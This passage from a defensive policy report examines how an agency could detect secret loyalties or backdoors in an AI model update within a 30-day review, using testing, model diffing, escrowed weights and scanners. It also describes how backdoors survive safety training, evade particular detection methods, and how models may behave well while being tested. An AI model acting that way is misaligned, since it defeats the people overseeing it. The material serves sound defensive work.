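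Three million tests in 30 days is realistic for an agency with a modest budget, but a person or an automated grader has to read the answers. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms alongside roughly three real cases. If the behaviour appears only 70% of the time when the trigger is present, and the grader recognises half of those cases, the agency needs about 8.6 million tests for the same 95% chance of catching one.

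Random testing is an impractical way to find a trigger that works like a password. A phrase of six words, each from a list of 2,000, has 6.4 × 10^19 possible forms. Such a phrase would almost never occur by accident in the agency's work, but an attacker could put it in a document at any time.

Reviewers are more likely to find a hidden objective if they choose prompts deliberately. The benefits agency might list 500 companies that appear in its files, write 20 situations and run each combination 20 times, changing only the company's name. This test would produce 200,000 answers and have a good chance of exposing a strong preference for any company on the list. It would probably miss a preference that also depended on a second condition, such as the type of claim.

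### Comparing the new version with the old

Model diffing makes the search easier by looking for what changed. When version B replaces version A, the examiner does not have to understand everything the new model does, only what it does differently. Kocher and colleagues developed a simple method that works as follows:

1. The examiner takes 1,000 pieces of ordinary text, which need have nothing to do with the suspected behaviour.
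2. At each of the first 30 positions in each text, both versions give every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher score makes the token more likely.
3. The examiner subtracts version A's scores from version B's and records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
4. After all 30,000 positions, a program counts how often each token made the list.
5. The examiner reads the most frequent tokens, guesses what they have in common and tests the guess on both versions.

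Suppose training has made version B loyal to a company called Halden. At some point in a text about gardening, the score for "Halden" might rise from −2.0 to −0.5. That makes the word roughly 4.5 times as likely, but if its probability started at one in ten million, it would still almost never appear in an answer. The method can still detect the rise, and if the rise recurs across thousands of positions, the company's name will appear near the top of the list.

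Kocher and colleagues tried this on a public replica of Marks and colleagues' model. The model had been trained to conceal its 52 false claims, but without any targeted questions, the method produced words related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and the name of a programming language. The choice of text also affected the results. Spanish text, for example, produced words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

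Other methods compare the two models' internal activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the differences over the first few tokens of random text and translated them into words. An AI investigator given these words was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate method to isolate the trained behaviour in ten test models.

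An examiner can also subtract one set of weights from the other without running any text through the models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods of all these kinds on models with planted backdoors. The best method translated the difference in weights into words, and in 11 of 12 settings its first ten words included one that named the backdoor. Such a word would give the benefits agency a much better lead than reading letters would.

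A supplier's notice of an update could help reviewers find hidden changes if it is specific enough to check the weights against. Bulut gave an AI reviewer a one-page summary of how the weights had changed and a brief stating what the update was supposed to change, then asked it whether the update did anything else that affected security. The reviewer raised almost no alarms when the brief allowed the hidden change, so a notice promising "general improvements" would be of little use.

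Agencies without the weights can still compare the two versions' written answers, for instance during the side-by-side testing period in GSA's clause. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an AI model reading answers from both versions described behavioural differences about as well as one method based on the models' internals. But the comparison covers only behaviour that appears in the collected answers, so it can still miss behaviour with a rare trigger.

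### Why the kind of update matters

Most of these experiments compare a model with a copy that researchers trained for one narrow purpose. A real update may change tone, coding ability, refusals and factual knowledge at the same time, so a hidden loyalty would be one of many differences. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated material into the training removed most of the signal their method relied on. They warn that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistically easy to interpret.

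Kocher and colleagues' method worked better when the training data was mixed, but their main test used at most two parts unrelated material to one part relevant. An attacker could use a much smaller share of relevant material. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into a model still took hold when poisoned examples made up only about 3% of the training data, though the model was trained on those examples tens of thousands of times in total. If 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in an update with 500,000 training examples, they would make up 0.05% of the data. It is unknown whether any current method would find the traces of such a backdoor.

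Small updates can also be hard to read. Developers often train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. Bulut's AI reviewer found none of the backdoors in adapters. As far as the tests could show, it also did no better than a short program following fixed rules. The experiments used a model with 270 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial ones, so they are weak evidence of how a capable reviewer would do on a commercial update.

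Kocher and colleagues' method requires both versions of a model to divide text into the same tokens. If a supplier replaces its model with one it has trained from scratch, the examiner may not be able to match the tokens, and almost everything inside the model will have changed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that even between related models, it can be hard to tell which features come from the new training. Deposited checkpoints would help, because examiners could compare one stage of training at a time.

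Attackers can also prepare for a particular method. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that an attacker could hide a backdoor either from methods based on outputs and internal activity or from methods based on weights. In each case the other kind of method still worked, so examiners should use both. An attacker might defeat both at once, but would find it harder to prepare without knowing which methods the examiner planned to use.

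### If nobody has kept version A

An examiner cannot subtract version A's scores, internal activity or weights without a copy of version A. Escrow is therefore useful even while the supplier is still in business. Even if the agency never needed the deposited model to draft letters, examiners would need it whenever the supplier proposed an update. The comparison would take little computing, because Kocher and colleagues' method needs only 30,000 tokens of text.

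For the simplest comparisons, the supplier could keep both versions running and provide the full list of scores for each token. The supplier wouldn't have to hand over any weights, but the agency would have to trust that the scores came from the right models. An examiner with the deposited files and their hashes can check that they did.

If version A is gone, a publicly available model may partly substitute for it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns normal behaviour but not a hidden response that those prompts never activate. The examiner then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for subjects on which they differ.

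In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The two models disagreed unusually strongly on ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which were close to the trigger but did not activate the behaviour. A benefits agency might similarly see disagreement on questions about a company's industry before it found the exact trigger. The method works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary password, because a password has no related subjects. The researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and they warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence".

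Examiners can also scan a model without a reference copy. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with planted triggers and raised no false alarms. The scanner depends on the model having memorised some of the poisoned training examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorisation when they tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own. Examiners should still run it, since it does not require an old version of the model.

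Comparing version B with version A can also mislead examiners, because the comparison may show no relevant difference if B inherited its loyalty from A. Examiners would then need to scan each version separately or compare both with an independent model. A series of deposits helps only if the first deposit was made before the model acquired the loyalty.

### Limits that more testing does not remove

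Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hidden behaviour planted in a model could survive safety training. Training against prompts designed to expose the behaviour sometimes taught the model to hide it better. Safety training is useful for other reasons, but if a supplier says version B has been through it, an agency should not accept that as evidence that the model has no secret loyalty.

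*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that some planted changes cannot be detected through queries. An examiner could query both the original model and the altered one and still have no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. The proof concerns models that sort inputs into categories. It implies that testing outputs alone cannot rule out a secret loyalty, though not that every secret loyalty is undetectable. Examiners with access to the weights may do better, but the paper also shows that for some simple kinds of model even the weights are not enough.

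Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* raises this problem for behavioural tests in general. It matters most for a broad loyalty, because a model that pursues a hidden goal could behave well until the review ends. The benefits agency could reduce the problem by running version B on caseworkers' real requests, which look like ordinary work. It should not act on version B's answers until the review is over.

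Looking inside the model does not fully solve this either. A model that knows a lot about a company will have internal features for that company, whether or not the model is loyal to it. The research agenda recommends checking whether the model gives one person or organisation special weight compared with similar ones, but warns that narrow loyalties may leave fainter traces.

### What 30 days could establish

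The table assumes that the review team is competent, the supplier cooperates and the model is an update rather than a new generation.

| What the reviewers have | What a clean review could reasonably establish | What the reviewers could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The new version does ordinary work well and shows no strong preference for the people and companies tested | A loyalty to anyone not on the list, or one with a rare trigger |
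| The new weights | The same, with more thorough questioning, and no sign of the backdoors that current scanners detect | Unfamiliar kinds of backdoor, and loyalties that leave few traces |
| The old and new weights | The same, and the supplier's description accounts for the main differences that the examiners found | A loyalty already in the old version, one buried in a large update, or one designed to defeat the methods used |

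Banerjee and Aarne consider outputs-only evaluation insufficient for national security. That seems right, since national security agencies are the most likely targets of a capable attacker. Reviewing outputs is still useful for a benefits agency because it will catch many ordinary faults, but it would be a mistake to record the result as evidence that the model has no secret loyalty.

A clean review can reduce the risk that an update contains a secret loyalty without coming close to removing it. Suppose one update in 1,000 is compromised, and a review of outputs catches 20% of compromised updates. An update that passes still has about a one in 1,250 chance of being compromised. If a comparison of both sets of weights catches 60%, the chance falls to about one in 2,500, half the risk that remains after the output review. Both the starting risk and the detection rates are guesses.

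If examiners had both sets of weights from the start, they could check the hashes, load the models and run the standard comparisons in the first week. They would then have about three weeks to follow up suspicious words, prompt both versions and ask the supplier to explain what it had changed. If the weights arrived on day 20, examiners might not have time to investigate the leads they found.

The files would also remain useful after the deadline. Bulut and Petrowitsch and colleagues both published their methods in November 2026, too late for anyone reviewing an update that summer. An agency whose escrow holder had kept both versions could have them examined again with these methods and could find a loyalty that the original review missed.
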